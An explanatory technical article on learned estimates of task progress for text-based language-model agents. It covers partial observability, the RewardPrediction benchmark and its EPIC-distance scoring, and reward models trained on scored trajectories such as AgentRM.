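# Learned estimates of task progress for text-based agents

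## What a progress estimator takes in and gives out

A text-based agent is a program, now usually a large language model, that works towards a goal by issuing written commands and reading written replies. The goal might be to put away the dishes in a simulated kitchen, buy shoes from an online shop or carry out a school science experiment. A progress estimator is a model that follows the agent's attempt and, at each step, gives a number for how close the agent is to the goal, usually on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (goal reached). Research papers also call these models reward predictors or reward models.

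An agent choosing between several commands can pick the one with the highest estimated progress. A training procedure can use the estimate to reward an agent at each step instead of once per attempt. A person or program supervising an agent can watch the estimate and step in when it stalls or falls.

### Why a reward at the end is not enough

Most environments built for text-based agents give a reward, but it tends to come late. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (Micheli and Fleuret, 2021) defines the reward for a household task as 1 if the agent has completed the goal and 0 if it has not. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the usual training data for language-model agents as having one success signal for a whole attempt. If an attempt of thirty commands fails because of two of them, the final 0 applies equally to all thirty.

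In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which earlier actions earned a later reward. In *TextWorld*, which describes a framework for generating text adventure games, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) estimate that in most such games even a player on the best possible route receives only one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps. They give the example of a switch that the player must flip to finish the game, though flipping it has no visible effect at the time. The game's replies do not make up for the infrequent rewards, because they normally concern the last command ("This chest is locked!") rather than the state of the quest.

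A graded final reward is only somewhat better than a yes or no. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at purchase. The reward is the share of the customer's requirements that the product meets, multiplied by a factor that penalises the wrong type of product. One instruction asks for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars. Sneakers that meet all four requirements except colour get 0.75. The agent can't tell from this score whether the mistake was a poor search query, the wrong choice of product or a button it forgot to press.

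One easy way to measure progress is to read the environment's internal state. The TextWorld engine keeps an exact record of each game's state, so it can provide intermediate rewards during training, as Côté and colleagues point out. Few settings outside purpose-built simulators offer this access, so a progress estimator has to work from the text alone.

### The hot potato

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, print a short attempt at a task from AlfWorld, a simulated household. The goal is "put a hot potato in diningtable". An expert solves it in six steps, numbered from 0:

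| Step | Command | Content of the reply | Progress label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to countertop 3 | a potato is among the things on the counter | 0.17 |
| 1 | take potato 1 | the agent now has the potato | 0.33 |
| 2 | go to microwave 1 | the microwave is closed | 0.50 |
| 3 | heat potato 1 | the heating worked | 0.67 |
| 4 | go to diningtable 1 | the agent has arrived; a bowl is on the table | 0.83 |
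| 5 | move potato 1 | the potato is on the table | 1.00 |

The labels climb by a sixth at each step because the expert's route has six steps.

The goal, *g*, is the sentence that sets the task. Each command is an action, *a*, and each reply is an observation, *o*. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt, and the history is the part of it up to the present step. The world state, *s*, is the full situation in the environment, including where every object is, whether it is hot or clean, and what is inside each closed cupboard. AlfWorld's engine stores the world state as a list of facts (for example, that the mug is in the microwave and that the microwave is closed), and the agent never sees this list.

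Shen and colleagues define the estimator as a function of the goal and the history:

f(g, o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ) → r̂ₜ

Here r̂ₜ is the progress estimate at step *t*, and rₜ is the true progress, which is the label in the last column of the example. Each row of the table shows an action and the observation it produced, so the estimate for step 4 can use everything from "go to countertop 3" through the arrival at the dining table. The estimator does not take the world state as input.

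### What one observation leaves out

Partial observability means that each observation reveals only part of the world state. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions change a hidden state and the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. Côté and colleagues treat text games as POMDPs, and most later work on text-based agents builds on the same model.

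Step 4 of the potato task shows how much information a reply can leave out. The reply begins "You arrive at diningtable 1" and then lists what is on the table. The agent is one command away from the goal, but it would get the same text if it were carrying a cold potato and still several commands away, or if its hands were empty and it had barely begun.

This omission is built into the environment's reply templates, which *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lists. The template for "go to" covers the place and the visible objects but has no slot for what the agent is carrying. The agent can find that out with the "inventory" command, but the reply gives only the object's name. To learn that the potato is hot, the agent must use "examine". Each of these commands uses a step.

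Shen and colleagues' data contain an even clearer example. After the expert has put the hot potato on the table, they append one random command, "go to toaster 1", and the reply is that the toaster has nothing on it. The label stays at 1.00 because the potato is still hot and on the table. They pair this trajectory with a failed one, in which an agent with the same goal issues random commands, opening drawers and walking past cabinets. The failed trajectory ends with the same command and reply, but its label is 0.00. An estimator that sees only the goal, the last command and the last reply must return the same number for both. If it returns 0.5, it is off by 0.5 on each trajectory, and any other number between 0 and 1 reduces the error on one by as much as it increases the error on the other.

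### Three ways to use the past

An estimator therefore needs some access to earlier steps. Designs differ in how they get it, and the term "stateless" can be misread as meaning that an estimator has no such access.

An estimator that reads only the last observation has no information about earlier steps, and it fails on the toaster example. A *stateless* estimator, in the sense Shen and colleagues use, carries nothing over from earlier estimates, but it may reread the entire history each time. At step 4, such an estimator can read the commands "take potato 1" and "heat potato 1" and the replies confirming that both worked, and can conclude that the agent is holding a hot potato. At step 5, it rereads the history from the beginning without using that conclusion.

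A *stateful* estimator keeps a memory between steps, usually a belief state, which is a running record of what the world state probably is. After step 3 of the potato task, the belief state might record that the agent is at the microwave and is holding a hot potato. When the estimator reads the reply at step 4, it updates only the agent's location.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a belief state, P(sₜ | hₜ), which is the probability of each possible world state given the history so far. In its AlfWorld version, the potato is at first equally likely to be in any of the places where the game could have put it. If there are five, each starts at 0.2. When the agent opens the fridge and finds no potato, the fridge drops to 0 and the other four rise to 0.25. After the agent finds a second place empty, the remaining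 three rise to one third each. When the agent sees the potato on countertop 3, that location goes to 1 and the rest to 0. Fixed rules update facts that are never in doubt, such as where the agent stands and what it carries.

Many systems keep a looser kind of belief state. In PABU, an agent that tracks its own progress, the belief state is a text containing the task, the current stage and a selection of past actions and observations. Jiang and colleagues state that it is not a probability distribution over hidden states. Kumar and colleagues see a drawback in keeping only a single best summary, because it leaves out competing possibilities. If the fridge turns out to be empty, an agent that recorded "the potato is in the fridge" will behave differently from one that recorded "the potato is in the fridge or, a little less likely, in the cabinet".

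A belief state is computed from the history of the attempt, so it cannot contain more information than the full history does. A stateless estimator that reads the full history could in principle compute the same belief at every step. The advantage of memory is practical, since the model does not have to reread the history at each step, but it may carry an early mistake forward.

Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, has an intermediate design, though it chooses actions and does not estimate progress. It sees the first observation and the five most recent distinct ones, and carries a learned numerical summary from step to step. That window covers the whole potato task but would lose the early part of a long search, for which the agent would need the summary.

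### Three things the number can mean

Papers on progress estimation aim at different quantities, sometimes under the same name.

*Closeness to the goal state* is a property of the situation. The goal state describes how the world must be for the goal to be reached, here with a hot potato on the dining table. Shen and colleagues write closeness as 1 − ‖sₜ − φ(g)‖, where φ turns the goal sentence into a goal state and the double bars denote the distance between that state and the present one. The formula does not specify how to measure distance, and the choice matters a good deal. The labels in the table measure it by steps along an expert's route. Shridhar and colleagues also report a score that counts satisfied conditions. For a hot potato on the countertop there are three: the agent has heated something, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. With the dining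 table in place of the countertop, the score is 0 until the agent heats the potato, then 0.33 until the potato is on the table, and then 1. Both measures are reasonable, but at step 4 the expert's route gives a progress of 0.83 and the count of conditions gives 0.33.

*Success probability*, which reinforcement learning researchers call value, is the chance that a given policy will reach the goal from the present step. A policy is the rule or model an agent uses to choose its actions. Success probability depends on the policy. The expert's chance is close to 1 even at step 0, where the closeness label is 0.17. If a policy that picks commands at random takes over at step 4 with the hot potato, its chance may be small, although the label there is 0.83. A time limit can also make success probability differ from closeness. Shridhar and colleagues stop a training attempt after 50 steps. An agent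 that stands at the microwave with a hot potato and one step left is close to the goal but certain to fail, because it needs two more commands, one to reach the table and one to put the potato down.

*Step correctness* is a judgment about an action. Going to the toaster after the potato is on the table is pointless, even though closeness stays at 1.00. Jiang and colleagues use a related idea when they prepare training data, marking as critical those actions in a successful attempt whose removal would prevent success. Judging actions in hindsight this way undervalues exploration. In a transcript that Micheli and Fleuret print, an agent told to rinse an egg first visits the sink, sees no egg there, and then finds one in the garbage can. The visit to the sink is not critical, because the agent would have succeeded without it, but the sink was a sensible place to look given what the agent knew.

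A model that scores the steps of an attempt, rather than only its final result, is called a process reward model, whatever quantity its scores represent. An estimator can be accurate for one quantity and look badly wrong when measured against another, so a reported error is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was the target.

### Five test environments

Shen and colleagues test progress estimators in five text environments:

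- **AlfWorld** sets household chores in simulated rooms, with six types of task such as heating, cleaning or cooling an object and putting it somewhere.
- **ScienceWorld**, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 elementary-science tasks in 10 connected locations, with simulated heat, electricity, chemistry and plant growth.
- **TextWorld** generates adventure games in which the player explores, collects objects and opens locks.
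- **WebShop** offers 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions.
- **BlocksWorld**, which Shen and colleagues take from the planning benchmark *PlanBench* (2022), asks for a given arrangement of coloured blocks; its rules, which *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reprints, let the agent lift only one block at a time.

Text environments differ greatly in how much of the world state they hide. The BlocksWorld replies that Shen and colleagues print include what the hand is holding and where blocks lie, so the latest observation comes close to a full description. In ScienceWorld, the contents of a container stay hidden until somebody opens it. In TextWorld, the description of a room with a locked chest may be the same whether or not the player has picked up the key. An estimator limited to the last observation might therefore work in BlocksWorld but fail in ScienceWorld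 or TextWorld.

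## The RewardPrediction benchmark and how accuracy is scored

Testing a progress estimator requires attempts with a trustworthy progress label at every step. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues published RewardPrediction, a benchmark of 2,454 such attempts, including the hot potato attempt, from the five environments described above. It can test any estimator, stateless or stateful, that returns a number for each step.

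### Expert attempts and random ones

The trajectories form 1,227 pairs, each with two attempts at the same goal. One attempt is by an expert who reaches the goal, and the other is by a program that issues random commands and fails.

| Environment | Pairs | Source of the expert attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 336 | training tasks, 56 from each of the six types |
| WebShop | 300 | a sample of 711 successful purchases by people |
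| BlocksWorld | 250 | half of an official set of 500 problems |
| ScienceWorld | 191 | test tasks that the game's built-in solver can finish |
| TextWorld | 150 | newly generated cooking and treasure-hunting games |

The label on an expert's step is t/T, where t is the step's number, starting from 1, and T is the total number of steps the expert took. Shen and colleagues then add zero to three random steps, spread over the beginning and end of the attempt, to weaken the link between its length and its progress. The added steps keep the reward the environment gives them. In one TextWorld game, the added step of examining an irrelevant box is labeled 0.00, and the five expert steps after it are labeled from 0.20 to 1.00. In the potato attempt, the added step is the final walk to the toaster.

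Random attempts normally have a label of 0 throughout. A random command can be useful by chance, so the construction procedure discards any random attempt that overlaps with an expert attempt.

The labels in the paper's ScienceWorld examples are the game's own scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and do not follow the t/T rule. In one example, the agent has to find a living thing and carry it to a yellow box. The label is 0.17 when the agent looks around and sees a baby wolf. It jumps to 0.67 when the agent declares the wolf its choice with the command "focus on", and is then 0.75 for six steps while the agent picks the wolf up and carries it between rooms. In the paired random attempt, the label rises to 0.08 because the agent happens to open a door.

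### EPIC distance

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* how a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and seems fine. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

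The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, compares two reward functions directly. It treats them as equal if they differ only in ways that never change which policy is best. Such changes include multiplying every reward by a positive number, adding a constant to every reward, and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ gives each state a value, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent gains reward by moving to a state with a high Φ but gives it back on leaving, so no route benefits overall.

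EPIC first cancels any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then takes the Pearson correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. Pearson correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they move in exactly opposite ways. The distance is

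D = (1/√2) · √(1 − ρ)

Cancelling the shaping is the difficult part. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), an exact calculation needs access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that some of the randomly drawn transitions are unlike any in a learned reward's training data, so the reward's values for them are inaccurate.

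Progress labels largely avoid both problems. If a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, every average in the formula becomes a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. The benchmark therefore computes its error by putting the correlation between estimates and labels into the formula for D. Shen and colleagues take this simplification from *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which used it to score rewards computed from images.

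*STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. It shifts both series to average zero, scales each to an arrow of length 1, and takes half the distance between the tips. Identical series give 0, uncorrelated series give 0.707 (their arrows are at right angles, so the tips are √2 apart), and opposite series give 1.

A distance D corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 − 2D². StateFactory, the estimator proposed with the benchmark, has an overall distance of 0.297, or a correlation of about 0.82. The best language-model judge tested scores 0.322, or about 0.79. Any distance above 0.707 means a negative correlation, so the estimates tend to fall when true progress rises.

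When D is an average over many cases, this conversion gives the highest possible average correlation, so it can overstate the actual one. For example, if an estimator is perfect on half the cases and has zero correlation on the other half, its average distance is 0.354. That converts to a correlation of 0.75, but the average correlation is 0.5.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for the estimated reward instead of the best policy for the true reward, R. The total reward it loses is at most

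16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K depends on how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two policies go through. If the sample leaves out a transition that either policy uses, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing. RewardPrediction samples one expert route and one random walk per task, and an agent guided by an estimator will visit many situations that lie on neither. A low distance on the benchmark is useful evidence, but the theorem's guarantee does not come with it.

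### What elapsed time scores

Shen and colleagues include a baseline that does not use the text. At step t of an attempt with T steps, it returns t/T, whether the agent is an expert or is issuing random commands. Its overall score is 0.540, which is much worse than StateFactory's but clearly better than the 0.707 of an estimator with no correlation.

A small calculation shows where this number comes from. Take an expert attempt and a random attempt of six steps each, with no added steps. The expert's labels rise from 1/6 to 1 and the random attempt's labels are all 0, while the baseline's estimates rise from 1/6 to 1 in both. Measured in sixths over the twelve steps, the estimates have a variance of 2.92, the labels have a variance of 4.52, and the covariance is 1.46. So

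ρ = 1.46 / √(2.92 × 4.52) ≈ 0.40

and D is about 0.55. For very long attempts, ρ approaches 1/√5, or 0.447, and D approaches 0.526. The reported 0.540 lies between the two.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark computes one correlation per pair. This is a reconstruction, since the paper describes the score only as an average over all trajectories. Correlation is undefined when every label is 0, so scoring each trajectory separately would require a special rule for those cases. If they counted as zero correlation, every random attempt in AlfWorld would contribute 0.707 and no estimator could average below 0.354 there, but StateFactory's reported score is 0.285. Elapsed time, which is nearly perfect on expert attempts, would score roughly 0.4 under that rule, but its reported score is 0.532.

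Scoring by pair also fits the example with the wolf, where elapsed time scores 0.52 and the reported ScienceWorld average is 0.508. It fits BlocksWorld less well, since a pair of four-step attempts should score about 0.56 but the reported average is 0.589. The added random steps may explain the difference, because a random move after the expert has finished can take the blocks apart again and return the label to 0.

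### What the labels measure

Since nearly all the failures in the benchmark are random, an estimator can score fairly well just by recognising competent behaviour. For example, an estimator could return 1 at every step of an expert attempt and 0 at every step of a random one, without measuring how far the expert has got. On the six-step pair, its correlation with the labels would be 0.82 and its distance would be 0.297, which happens to equal StateFactory's overall score. StateFactory works differently, but a reader could not distinguish the two from the overall score alone.

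An estimator that counts steps when the agent looks competent, and returns 0 otherwise, would do even better. It would get a perfect score on the six-step pair without knowing how long the attempt will last, because correlation is unaffected by scale. On the actual potato pair, which includes an extra walk to the toaster, it would score about 0.05. Adding at most three steps is not enough to stop this shortcut from working.

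The labels also assume that every expert step represents equal progress, so each step's value depends on the length of the expert's particular route. When the expert is at the microwave with a hot potato, two of the route's six commands remain and the label is 0.67. If the expert had first looked in six empty cupboards, the route would have had twelve steps and the label at the same point would have been 0.83. An estimator cannot determine the route's final length during such a search.

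The labels can also give credit for luck. The AlfWorld expert walks straight to the countertop where the potato is, although the goal doesn't mention that countertop. For an agent without inside knowledge, this would be a lucky guess, but it would still earn credit for a sixth of the task. Labels can also differ when the situations are identical. In one BlocksWorld pair, the expert and the random agent both begin by lifting the red block off the orange one, and both get the same reply, but the expert's label is 0.13 and the random agent's is 0.00. The random agent then puts the block back and lifts it again, so 0 is fair for the attempt as a whole, but no estimator can match both labels at the first step. The filter for overlapping attempts evidently lets a single shared step through.

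WebShop's expert attempts come from people, who sometimes take detours, and the label rises during the detours too. One shopper looking for a gluten-free meal opens the page for some chickpea pasta (0.40), reads the description (0.60), clicks back to the product page (0.80) and buys the pasta (1.00). The label is twice as high on the second visit to the product page as on the first, although the shopper was one click from the purchase both times. Some of the increase is defensible, because the shopper now knows more about the pasta, but the click back added no knowledge and still raised the label by 0.20. Another shopper, looking for sandals, pages through three more screens of search results while the label climbs from 0.14 to 0.57.

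The benchmark's most serious gap is that it contains almost no behavior between that of the expert and that of the random agent. A capable agent that fails might heat the wrong vegetable, buy a suitable meal that costs too much, or put the potato on the table and then pick it up again. The random WebShop agent opens the page of a gluten-free burrito that costs $100, over the $50 limit, but returns to the search page without buying it. Anyone supervising a real agent would mostly see near-misses, reversals and competent failures, and a good score on RewardPrediction is little evidence of how an estimator handles them.

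### Why 0.8 need not mean 80% done

Gleave and colleagues prove that multiplying either series by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change D. An estimator whose output rose linearly with true progress, from 0.50 at the start of a task to 0.60 at the end, would therefore get a perfect score.

EPIC distance does not test whether thresholds on the estimate mean anything. This is harmless if an agent only needs to pick the best of several commands within one task, but it matters to a supervisor who wants to interrupt an agent when the estimate drops below 0.3 or accept its work at 0.95. If the correlation is computed separately for each pair, as the baseline's score suggests, an estimator can use a different scale for every task without penalty. An estimate of 0.8 in one kitchen could then stand for the same true progress as 0.4 in another.

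In Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-based tasks, the true reward only distinguishes goal states from all other states. They take a low distance to mean only that the estimator separates goal states from the rest.

### Subgoals annotated by people

An older approach is to have people mark the milestones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, built a benchmark of nine types of task with 1,013 task environments, and wrote subgoals by hand for most of the types. For "clean an egg and put it in microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. A text-matching rule checks for each one. With K subgoals g₁ to g_K, the progress rate at step t is

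rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where f is 1 if state sᵢ matches subgoal gₖ and 0 if it does not. In tasks where a direct comparison is possible, such as filling in a spreadsheet, a similarity score between the present state and the finished one takes the place of the subgoals.

Under this scheme, an agent gets no credit for walking past a cupboard, however many steps it takes. The attempts come from language models, so they include many partial successes. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, two models of the time, completed only 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks, but their average progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

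Ma and colleagues checked the progress rate against human judgment. For each of eight tasks, four of the paper's authors rated 60 attempts on a five-point scale from 0% to 100% without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. The raters judged whole attempts, so this supports the final progress rate more than the values at earlier steps. Shen and colleagues report no comparable check on their interpolated labels.

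The two benchmarks also measure progress in ScienceWorld differently. Ma and colleagues rewrote its subgoals because they considered the game's own too sparse and too unevenly weighted to reflect what a language model had achieved. RewardPrediction keeps this unevenness, as in the wolf task, where a single command raises the score from 0.17 to 0.67.

Hand-written subgoals have drawbacks as labels for an estimator. The progress rate is the highest value reached so far, so it never falls. An agent that cleans the egg and then throws it away keeps its progress rate of 0.75, and an estimator that correctly lowered its estimate would appear wrong. The method also requires a single fixed order of subgoals for every task, so Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems to meet this requirement. They considered having language models write the subgoals, but the models available in 2024 could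 not do it accurately.

### Progress from a website's own state

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, June 2026) presents WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites that the researchers built themselves. When an agent clicks or types, the action goes to an exact model of the site, which computes the new state, and the site draws the page from that state. The researchers therefore have a complete record of what happened and need no annotators.

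The recorded state includes the agent's position, such as the current page, search filters and open windows, and the facts about items that the site has revealed so far. A belief state would have to reconstruct those facts from the text. In the chickpea pasta example, a record like this could grow when the shopper opened the description, but it would not grow when the shopper clicked back.

WebStep also includes near-misses on purpose. Most tasks have one correct item and one or more "hard negatives", which look identical to it in a list of results but differ in a detail, such as the seller, that appears only on the item's own page. All six agents in the study found the correct item less often as the number of hard negatives rose from one to three. The two strongest, from OpenAI and Anthropic, lost about 10% of their success rate, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%.

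Chung and colleagues report several measures for each attempt instead of one progress number. *Exploration* succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. *Execution* is the success rate among attempts where exploration succeeded. *Coverage* is the share of relevant facts the agent saw. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, have similar overall success rates of 37.1% and 34.4%. UI-TARS finds the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl more often completes the task after finding the item (78.6% against 73.9%).

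Chung and colleagues also use the exact record to find where an attempt went wrong. They line up a failed attempt with a successful one at the last state the two share and compare what each agent did next. Some agents opened the wrong item at that point, some finished too early, and some continued when they should have stopped. This comparison is more like judging whether a step was correct than measuring how close the agent is to the goal.

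WebStep's measures cannot directly replace the t/T labels, because they do not include a progress value for every step. A program could in principle compute one by counting the steps remaining from any state, since the site models are deterministic and each task comes with a shortest solution. These labels would fall when an agent undid its work, and identical states in the same task would always have the same label.

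The agents in the study work from screenshots and mouse clicks, so testing text-based estimators would first require a written version of each page. The sites are more predictable than real ones, and the instructions come from templates. The exact record exists only because the researchers wrote the sites' code, so a live website would not provide it.

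## Reward models trained on scored trajectories

Researchers can use progress labels to train an estimator as well as to test one. Shen and colleagues trained six stateless reward models as baselines for their benchmark, one for each of its five environments and one for all five together.

### From a history to a number

The input is plain text, with markers showing where the goal, each action and each observation begin and end. At step 3 of the potato task, it contains the goal, then the actions and observations from "go to countertop 3" through "heat potato 1" and the observation that the heating worked. It includes no instructions about what to do with the text.

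A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, processes the text. A language model normally represents a text as a long list of numbers and converts them into a probability for each possible next word. Shen and colleagues add an output layer that instead computes the progress estimate as a single weighted sum of those numbers. They train the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to the model's layers. This takes less computing power than training all the weights and makes the model less likely to lose what it learned in earlier training.

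The model reads the whole history again at every step, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens, or word pieces.

### Learning from pairs

Each training example is a pair of histories, one of which has a higher progress label than the other. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which uses the difference between two scores to predict which of two candidates wins a comparison. It is now the default way to train reward models on human preferences, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

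For example, the better history might be the potato attempt up to the heating (label 0.67), and the worse one the random attempt at the same goal up to the opening of an empty drawer (label 0.00). If the model at first scores them 0.4 and 0.9, the difference is −0.5, σ(−0.5) is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once they reach 2 and −1, the difference is 3, σ(3) is 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.05.

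The labels only determine which history is better, so labels of 0.67 and 0.50 would have given the same loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the model's scores, so scores of 102 and 99 would give the same loss as 2 and −1. The model therefore learns which of two histories is further along, but not how much further, and no particular score means that the task is finished.

Shen and colleagues mention adding a centering term to the loss, but the formula they print omits it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the training library they used, defines this term as the square of r_better + r_worse. The term pulls the average score towards zero, but it does not make equal steps of progress produce equal changes in the score.

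*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward used to pick the best response needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the ranking. EPIC distance also depends on the spacing between scores. If a model scores the six expert steps of the potato task as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the order is perfect, but the correlation with the evenly spaced labels is 0.91 and the distance is 0.22. Some of the error of a model trained on pairs may therefore come from uneven spacing.

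### Inside and outside the training environment

Each single-environment model learned from 35,000 pairs, and the combined model learned from all 175,000. The table gives the EPIC distances Shen and colleagues report for these models, with each model's own environment in bold. The last row is the baseline that returns the share of the attempt's steps taken so far.

| Trained on | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
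|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | **0.212** | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | **0.305** | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | **0.242** | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | **0.472** | 0.556 |
| TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | **0.203** |
| All five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| Elapsed time | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 |

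The single-environment models had an average error of 0.29 in their own environments and 0.60 in the others, an increase of 109%, although Shen and colleagues report it as 138%. In 16 of the 20 transfers to a new environment, the trained model did worse than elapsed time. The best transfer was from AlfWorld to TextWorld, with an error of 0.414. Both environments involve finding and moving objects, but the transfer in the other direction was barely better than elapsed time.

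The WebShop model scores 0.706 or 0.707 in three of the other environments, which means no correlation. Scores this close to 0.707 are odd, because even random estimates would correlate a little with the labels in individual attempts, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively, and this variation would bring the average distance slightly below 0.707. The model may be giving almost the same number to every history in those environments.

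Shen and colleagues conclude that the models learn surface patterns of one environment rather than a general notion of progress. The training data make this likely. If most failures come from random commands, a model can reduce its loss by learning what random commands look like in a particular environment, such as opening empty drawers in AlfWorld, but this does not help it in a shopping environment.

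BlocksWorld is difficult even for the model trained on it. A random agent there uses the same few commands as the expert, so the two may be harder to tell apart, and the model has to work out whether a move brings the blocks closer to the required arrangement.

The combined model's average of 0.282 is the best overall result Shen and colleagues report, slightly ahead of StateFactory's 0.297. It beats the specialist models in AlfWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld and does slightly worse in WebShop and BlocksWorld. A single small model can therefore learn to estimate progress in five very different environments, and the poor transfer results come from the unfamiliar environments, not a general weakness of training on labels. Shen and colleagues did not test the combined model in a sixth environment, so its results do not show whether varied training helps in new ones. They also do not mention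 keeping the benchmark's tasks out of the training data, and any overlap would inflate the scores in familiar environments.

### The VLWM critic

Shen and colleagues also tested a critic that had not been trained on any of the five environments. It belongs to the Vision Language World Model (VLWM), which Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues trained mainly on videos of everyday tasks (*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, 2025). VLWM writes plans that describe the resulting change after each action, such as a skillet going from cold to hot after the agent preheats it. The critic, a separate model with about a billion parameters, reads a goal and a plan and returns a cost.

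Much of the critic's training needs no human labels. A program takes the first part of a plan and adds either the correct next step or a step from an unrelated task. The critic learns to assign a lower cost after the correct step is added and a higher cost after the unrelated one. It also learns to give a correctly ordered plan a lower cost than the same steps shuffled. Chen and colleagues supplement these examples with existing datasets, including preferred and rejected answers to questions. The loss again compares pairs, penalising the critic unless the better plan's cost is lower by at least 1.

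In one test, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant steps to the end of a complete plan and checked whether the critic's cost was lowest where the original plan ended. On plans produced in the same way as the training data, accuracy was 96.9%, against 8.8% for guessing. On plans from other sources, which listed only actions, accuracy was 50.0%, against 12.1% for guessing. Removing the descriptions of changes from the first set of plans reduced accuracy to 88.1% overall and from 90.1% to 64.0% for one collection of kitchen videos. The critic's accuracy evidently depends on these descriptions, and the replies in text games are often less explicit.

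On RewardPrediction, the critic's overall distance of 0.738 means that its output correlates negatively with true progress, as a cost should. The comparison is fair only if Shen and colleagues reversed the sign first, and they do not state whether they did.

The results for individual environments give more reason to check the sign of the critic's scores. The distances are 0.896 in TextWorld and 0.823 in AlfWorld, which correspond to average correlations of −0.61 and −0.35 or lower. A critic whose scores were unrelated to progress would have a distance of about 0.707. Reversing the sign changes a distance D into √(1 − D²), so the distance would fall to 0.44 or less in TextWorld and 0.57 or less in AlfWorld. In the other three environments, with reported distances of 0.636 to 0.673, it could rise to as much as 0.77. The overall distance would be at most 0.65. Until the sign is known, the reported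 overall distance of 0.738 is weak evidence against this way of training a critic, and the 60% reduction in error that Shen and colleagues claim for StateFactory over the critic is equally uncertain.

### AgentRM

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result on unfamiliar tasks. Its reward model has eight billion parameters and was trained on WebShop, AlfWorld and ScienceWorld.

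The researchers first trained a language-model agent on a quarter of the available expert attempts. The agent then explored the remaining tasks by tree search, which tries several actions from the same point and continues from the more promising ones. From each new point in the tree, the agent continued to the end of the task and received the environment's final reward. The search valued each point at the average final reward of the continuations that passed through it. If the agent had just picked up a potato and went on to succeed in three out of four continuations, that point would have a value of 0.75.

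In AlfWorld, where the final reward is 0 or 1, this value estimates the agent's success probability. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, it estimates the final score. Xia and colleagues discarded points that the search had visited fewer than three times and trained the reward model to predict the remaining values by minimising squared error. Unlike the pairwise loss, squared error ties the model's predictions to a definite scale. Minimising it also encourages correct ordering. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) derives an upper bound on ordering errors that shrinks with the squared error.

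In the main test, an agent based on LLaMA-3-8B, with no training on these tasks, attempted each one five times, and AgentRM selected the best attempt. The table compares the results with those of a single attempt in which the agent always chose its most probable output. Scores are average progress or success rates, in percent.

| Task | In AgentRM's training? | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
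| WebShop | yes | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| AlfWorld | yes | 51.1 | 67.7 |
| ScienceWorld | yes | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (moving and handling objects) | no | 52.1 | 70.6 |
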